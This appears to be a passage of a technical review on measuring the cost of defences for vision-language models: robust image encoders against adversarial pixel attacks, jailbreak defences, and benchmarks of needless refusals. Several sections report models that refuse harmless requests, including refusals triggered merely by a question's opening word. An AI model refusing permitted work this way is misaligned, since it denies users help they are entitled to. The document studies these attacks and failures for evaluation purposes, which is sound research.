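Malik and colleagues' June 2026 results include an encoder that beats FARE-4 on both figures. They retrained LLaVA's projector and language model for each encoder and measured clean and attacked accuracy on 500 images. The attacked scores below are for their ensemble attack at 8/255, twice the largest budget Schlarmann and colleagues used on VQAv2. The last column compares each model with the undefended one.

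| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean VQAv2 (%) | Attacked, 8/255 (%) | Utility loss (points) | Break-even share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (original) | 75.5 | 0 | | |
| FARE-4 | 67.1 | 19.1 | 8.4 | 30 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 65.1 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| AdvXL-G | 67.5 | 32.4 | 8.0 | 20 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 72.4 | 37.6 | 3.1 | 8 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 67.6 | 42.8 | 7.8 | 15 |

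Sim-CLIP, like FARE, keeps CLIP's features close to their original values. AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP's encoder, was instead trained on attacked web images and their captions. It dominates FARE-4, Sim-CLIP-4 and AdvXL-G. AdvXL-G is a larger encoder that had the same kind of web training and was then trained further on attacked ImageNet photographs. Its lower scores suggest that the ImageNet stage worsens question answering overall, though the two encoders also differ in size.

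In the last row, Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA's projector and language model on attacked images, without changing the encoder. Accuracy under attack rose by 5.2 points and clean accuracy fell by 4.7, so the extra training is worthwhile only if attackers alter nearly half of the images or if successful attacks are especially harmful. At 8/255, the resulting accuracy under attack is 42.8%, so even the most robust model in this table does no better than the question-only model, which scores 43.0%.

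Malik and colleagues' scores come from 500 questions, so small differences between them are uncertain. AdvXLCLIP-L's measured loss is 3.1 points, but its true loss could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 6 if the models disagree about as often as in the invented 500-question test. Its 18.5-point lead over FARE-4 under attack is far too large to be due to chance.

These scores are not directly comparable with those from the 2024 study, because Malik and colleagues used a simpler attack. At 4/255, FARE-4 scores 40.9% under their attack, up from 30.5% in the earlier study. Weaker testing therefore explains much of the apparent improvement from FARE-4's earlier 30.5% to the 57.8% that AdvXLCLIP-L scores under the simpler attack at the same budget.

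*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much smaller change. Like FARE, its method, DAFT, pulls the features of an attacked image towards the original encoder's features for the clean one. It also requires the attacked image's features to match the image's own caption better than the most similar caption from another image. The resulting encoder can replace LLaVA's without retraining the rest of the model.

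Wang and colleagues trained all the robust encoders in their comparison on COCO images at 4/255 and attacked 1,000 questions. PMG-AFT is the version of TeCoA that uses the original model as a guide.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean VQAv2 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (original) | 76.7 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| TeCoA | 61.4 | 38.3 | 30.7 |
| PMG-AFT | 60.3 | 36.6 | 29.7 |
| FARE | 67.6 | 40.2 | 33.0 |
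| DAFT | 66.7 | 41.4 | 34.5 |

FARE and DAFT both dominate TeCoA and PMG-AFT here. In the 2024 results, however, TeCoA-4 was slightly ahead of FARE-4 under attack, which is another reason not to give much weight to differences of about a point.

DAFT, which Wang and colleagues emphasise is the most robust method, scores 1.5 points higher than FARE on VQAv2 under attack at 4/255 but 0.9 points lower on clean images. It therefore gives more right answers than FARE only when attackers have altered more than about 38% of the images. DAFT gives more right answers than the original encoder when more than 23% of the images are altered, compared with 22% for FARE. With 1,000 attacked questions, each attacked score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is uncertain which of the two methods does better under attack.

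Every robust encoder in this table may have benefited from training on the same kind of photographs as those in VQAv2, which come from COCO. The scores may therefore overstate how robust LLaVA would be on other images.

All three studies include FARE, which allows a rough comparison of the newer encoders. AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE on both figures by more than 5 points, while DAFT's scores are within 1.5 points of FARE's. But AdvXLCLIP-L needs web-scale training on attacked images, and LLaVA's projector and language model have to be retrained to use it. Someone who can replace only the encoder has to choose from methods like FARE and DAFT, and the trade-off these methods offer has changed little since 2024.

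## What VQAv2 does not show about a defence's cost

VQAv2 consists of short questions about everyday photographs, so utility loss measured on it reflects only that kind of use. A defence that lowers VQAv2 accuracy by a few points can still badly damage a model's ability to read small writing or recognise satellite images. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests of a kind that VQAv2 almost never includes.

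### The same encoders on other tests

Schlarmann and colleagues tested their robust encoders on several tasks besides VQAv2. The table shows LLaVA's scores on unaltered images, except in the last row, where the encoder classified images without LLaVA.

| Test | Original encoder | FARE-4 | Share lost (%) | TeCoA-4 | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQA-I (science questions with images) | 64.5 | 62.3 | 3 | 59.9 | 7 |
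| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 8 | 63.2 | 15 |
| POPE (is this object present?) | 84.5 | 76.3 | 10 | 72.2 | 15 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 11 | 88.3 | 24 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 61.6 | 21 | 48.6 | 37 |
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 37.1 | 27.6 | 26 | 20.7 | 44 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 18.3 | 71 | 22.5 | 64 |

With FARE-4, LLaVA loses 8% of its VQAv2 score but 26% of its TextVQA score, so someone who uses the model to read signs and labels loses about one right answer in four. The two losses are closer in percentage points (6.2 and 9.5) because LLaVA starts much lower on TextVQA.

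Models can guess some VQAv2 answers from the question alone, which probably explains much of why the defences lose a smaller share of accuracy on VQAv2 than on TextVQA. Measured against LLaVA's lead over Goyal and colleagues' question-only model, the VQAv2 loss is 20% for FARE-4 and 36% for TeCoA-4. These shares are much closer to the TextVQA losses of 26% and 44%, as we would expect if questions about text in an image rarely reveal what the text says.

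The loss on POPE is also more serious than the raw scores suggest. POPE is scored by F1, which is high only if the model reports most of the objects that are present and few that are absent. About half of the objects in the questions are present, so a program that always answers "yes" would score about 67. LLaVA's lead over that program falls from almost 18 points to less than 10 with FARE-4, and to about 5 with TeCoA-4.

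The largest loss is on EuroSAT, where CLIP matches satellite images to the names of ten kinds of land, such as forest or river. Accuracy falls from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE-4, and guessing would give about 10%. FARE-4 also does worse here than TeCoA-4, which it beats on every other test in the table. Both methods trained the encoder on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects from ordinary viewpoints, and this training did little to preserve what the encoder knew about pictures taken from above.

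LLaVA might lose less than this on questions about satellite images, because classification uses the encoder's summary vector, while LLaVA uses the vectors for the separate patches. But LLaVA gets all its visual information from this encoder, so anyone planning to use it on satellite images should test it on them first.

### What short questions about everyday photographs leave out

The photographs in VQAv2 mostly show people, animals, vehicles, food and rooms, and most of the answers are one word. Accuracy on VQAv2 is therefore weak evidence of how a defence affects a model's performance on documents, charts and medical scans, or on tasks such as writing a long description, doing a calculation or locating an object in the picture.

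Few VQAv2 questions require fine distinctions. "What kind of vehicle is this?" is a typical question, while "Which model of car is this?" is much less common. Schlarmann and colleagues' classification results suggest that robust training most damages the ability to make fine distinctions. On STL-10, a set of ten broad categories such as cats and ships, the encoder's accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 96.0% with FARE-4. On a set of car models, it fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE-4 and to 37.9% with TeCoA-4.

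A specialised test is useful only if the undefended model can do the task. On PCAM, a two-way test of whether tissue contains a tumour, the original encoder scored 52.0% and FARE-4 scored 50.0%. The small drop does not show that FARE-4 is safe for medical images, because the original encoder scored little better than guessing.

Some researchers use MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions that test recognition, reading, knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and maths. The answers can be long, so GPT-4 grades each one from 0 to 1. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper, gives MM-Vet scores for three models with and without random noise on the images. Adding noise is also a test-time defence, so these scores give some idea of how much it could reduce a model's performance.

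| Model | Noise | Overall | Reading | Spatial | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | no | 33.0 | 23.9 | 28.5 | 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | yes | 31.3 | 21.9 | 25.7 | 3.8 |
| InternVL2 | no | 59.9 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 65.4 |
| InternVL2 | yes | 54.4 | 66.8 | 61.1 | 53.5 |

LLaVA's overall score falls by 1.7 points, but its maths score falls by two thirds, from 11.5% to 3.8%. Those maths scores would correspond to three right answers out of 26 and then one. A breakdown by ability can show where to look for damage, but a group this small can't show how large the damage is.

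InternVL2, a stronger model, lost more points than LLaVA in every column. LLaVA-1.5 is so weak at reading and maths that a defence can't lower its scores much. Its losses may therefore understate how many points a newer model that people use for these tasks would lose with the same defence.

The noise also made the models less safe, which no accuracy test would detect. When the models continued prompts that often lead to toxic writing, noisy images raised the rate of toxic continuations from 57.7% to 60.1% for LLaVA, and from 34.8% to 44.1% for MiniGPT-4, the third model in the comparison.

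### Robust encoders on unusual images

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) audits 22 models, including six robust CLIP encoders (four FARE and two TeCoA). The audit used images that are difficult for reasons other than tiny pixel changes. Some showed objects with the wrong name written on them. Others came from ImageNet-A, 7,500 real photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong but people usually recognise. A third set had computer-generated animals in odd scenes, such as green dogs wearing clothes on a foggy day.

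Jia and colleagues tested robust CLIP on classification, question answering and outlining objects, and concluded that it did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. In classification, for example, the robust encoders scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on real objects with misleading labels, both lower than ordinary CLIP's scores.

They suggest that robust training can make these weaknesses worse, and point out that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was comparable. But the robust encoders were trained on ImageNet, so they should do best there. In Schlarmann and colleagues' results, FARE-4 lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on ImageNet and by an average of 12.0 points on 13 other datasets. An encoder that is worse at recognising things in general will also do worse on difficult photographs, even without any special weakness. For the misleading labels, one could separate the two explanations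 by testing the same objects with and without the writing and comparing how far each encoder's accuracy falls.

The audit's question-answering results also don't translate directly into losses for LLaVA. Jia and colleagues connected the CLIP encoders to an older question-answering network, and acknowledge that this set-up may not capture how complete systems behave. Still, the audit is a good reason to test a robust encoder on unusual photographs before describing it as robust in general.

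### Defences against harmful requests

Many defences aim instead to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Researchers usually measure attack success on a set of harmful prompts and utility on a separate set of ordinary questions. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the utility test has to detect needless refusals as well as wrong answers.

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four such defences using 200 harmful prompts, and measured utility with MM-Vet. VLGuard trains the model further on examples of safe behaviour, and AdaShield adds a warning to the prompt. JailGuard and CIDER are detectors, which Weng and colleagues set up to refuse any input that looked suspicious.

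| MM-Vet score | No defence | VLGuard | AdaShield | JailGuard | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.26 | | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 0.20 | | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the detectors reduce utility, probably because they misclassify many ordinary inputs as attacks. JailGuard, for example, rotates the image and flags the input if the model's responses differ too much. A model may well answer differently about a sign when it is upside down, even if nobody has tampered with the image.

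They also conclude that VLGuard and AdaShield have little effect on utility or improve it. This is true of AdaShield on average, as the mean score over the six models is 0.300 without it and 0.295 with it. But AdaShield halved LLaVA-1.5's score, and the improvement in LLaVA-1.6 doesn't help someone who runs LLaVA-1.5, so evaluators should report utility for each model separately.

Weng and colleagues also found that a low attack success rate can come from poor comprehension, as some undefended models avoided harmful answers because they had misunderstood the task. A utility test helps detect this too, since a model that misunderstands harmful requests is likely to misunderstand ordinary ones.

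These utility tests are small. If a defence changes 9% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, as in the invented 500-question test, a loss measured on MM-Vet's 218 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points. LLaVA-1.5's score stayed at 0.31 with VLGuard, but the true loss could therefore still be several points. *Steering Away from Harm*, a 2025 paper on a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity, used only 100 MM-Vet questions, which would raise the margin to about 6 points. It also used 200 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which tests 20 visual abilities, and 250 harmless text prompts that a model should not refuse.

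### Needless refusals

The 250 harmless prompts come from XSTest, which was designed for text-only language models, but a picture can also trigger a refusal. In *MOSSBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 300 requests with images that might alarm an overcautious model, and had other people check that the requests were harmless. Some models refused up to 76% of them. The safer models tended to refuse more, so a defence that lowers attack success may also increase needless refusals.

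Refusing questions that look sensitive would barely change a model's accuracy on VQAv2. Suppose one VQAv2 question in 1,000 looks sensitive enough to trigger a refusal (an invented figure). If a defended model refused 76% of those questions and would otherwise have scored 74.5% on them, its accuracy would fall by less than 0.06 percentage points. A random sample of 500 questions would contain no such question about 61% of the time.

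The wording of VQAv2's questions can also hide refusals. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA further trained on VLGuard's examples. More than 80% of the harmless questions in that data begin with "What", while "Share" appears only in harmful ones. The model learned to associate the opening word with refusal, so opening a harmless question with "Share" instead of "What" could make it refuse.

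Many VQAv2 questions begin with "What", and almost none with "Share". A model with this fault could therefore answer VQAv2 normally and still refuse harmless requests from users who word them differently. MM-Vet, where VLGuard did not seem to lower LLaVA's score, may miss the fault too. Evaluators can check for it by rewording a few hundred harmless questions with different openings and counting the refusals. Chen and colleagues also tried a training method that removes harmful knowledge without teaching the model to refuse, and report that it cut needless refusals by more than 84%.

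Deciding which refusals are needless can be difficult. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe images containing written instructions. They used 1,200 harmful instructions and a harmless version of each. When the instructions were harmless, 17 of the models refused less than 2% of the time, but Llama 4 Scout did so 12.7% of the time. When the instructions were harmful, refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1.

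Asking for a description of an image is harmless in itself, but a full description would repeat the dangerous text. Ren and colleagues think the best response describes the harmless parts and warns about the rest. Even the best model, GPT-5 Nano, did this only 12.9% of the time. An evaluator who counted every refusal as needless would mark GPT-4.1 down for caution that some operators want. The harmless versions give a clearer count of needless refusals, because there is no good reason to refuse them.

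The count of refusals also depends on how a model refuses. A script that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will miss unusual refusals. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that locate objects by giving coordinates. Some of them refuse with a written message and a meaningless box in the corner of the image. A script that read only the coordinates would record a wrong location instead of a refusal.

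### Does training on VQAv2 hide the damage?

Liu and colleagues included questions from VQAv2's training split in the data for LLaVA-1.5. The validation questions are about different photographs, but LLaVA was trained on the same kinds of questions and answers. This could make its VQAv2 score less sensitive to damage from a defence. A model that has learned that "2" is a common answer to "How many" questions can give that answer when the image is unclear, and will often be right.

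OpenFlamingo's developers trained it on web pages and captioned images instead of VQAv2. In Schlarmann and colleagues' results, it lost 5% of its VQAv2 score and 22% of its TextVQA score with FARE-4, and 8% and 35% with TeCoA-4. The gap between the two tests is therefore just as clear in a model that was not trained on VQAv2. LLaVA's smallest loss was on SQA-I, which was not in its training data. Both results suggest that the loss depends more on how much visual detail a question requires than on whether the model was trained on that dataset.

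FARE-4 removed almost half of OpenFlamingo's lead over the question-only model on VQAv2, but only a fifth of LLaVA's. This is weak evidence that practice protects LLaVA, because the question-only model was itself trained on VQAv2 and is therefore a poor estimate of what OpenFlamingo could guess without the image.

A better test would be to train two copies of LLaVA, one with VQAv2's training questions and one without, and give both the same robust encoder. If the copy trained on VQAv2 lost much less accuracy on VQAv2 but about the same on other tests, that training would be hiding some of the damage done by the encoder. An easier check is to write a few hundred new questions about the same photographs, in a different style and with longer answers, and see whether accuracy falls more on these than on the original questions.

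### Keeping VQAv2 and choosing other tests

VQAv2 is still worth using despite these limits, because it is large, easy to score and allows comparison with published results for other robust encoders. Several tests of needless refusals are much smaller, with 250 to 300 items each. *CSR-Bench* (2026), which has 296, describes coverage of such refusals as still limited for models that take images.

Small tests can detect large losses. The fall in accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images would be obvious with 50 images. An evaluator can therefore use VQAv2 for a precise figure, then add one or two smaller tests of the abilities the defence is most likely to damage.

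| Defence | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder | TextVQA | POPE, or images from the intended field of use |
| Noise, blur or compression | TextVQA | MM-Vet, with scores for each ability |
| Rewording the question or voting | Captions or other long answers | SQA-I or other reasoning questions |
| Detector | False alarms on clean images of unfamiliar kinds | Harmless requests that look sensitive |
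| Safety training or warnings in the prompt | Harmless requests that look sensitive | MM-Vet, with varied question openings |

Robust encoders and image preprocessing affect the visual information available to the model, so they should be tested on tasks that depend on fine detail. Needless refusals are a smaller concern for robust encoders, which did not make LLaVA more likely to refuse harmful prompts in a test by Schlarmann and colleagues. Given 40 such prompts with an unaltered image, LLaVA produced harmful output for 12 with the original encoder, 13 with FARE-4 and 14 with TeCoA-4.

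Safety training often changes the language model's behaviour but leaves the image encoder alone, so the more likely side effect is that the model refuses harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* sets three goals for such training: refusing harmful requests, keeping the general ability to locate objects, and answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Evaluators should measure all three for models that locate objects, because VQAv2 does not test that ability.

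A service's own mix of requests determines how much weight each test deserves. If a share $w_k$ of its requests are of kind $k$ and the defence lowers accuracy on that kind by $U_k$ points, the overall loss is

$$U = \sum_k w_k U_k .$$

A service using FARE-4 would lose about 6.9 points of accuracy if 80% of its questions were everyday ones and 20% were about text in images. That is close to the 6.2 points lost on VQAv2. If all its questions were about text in images, it would lose 9.5 points from a starting accuracy of 37.1%. TextVQA should be the main test for such a service.
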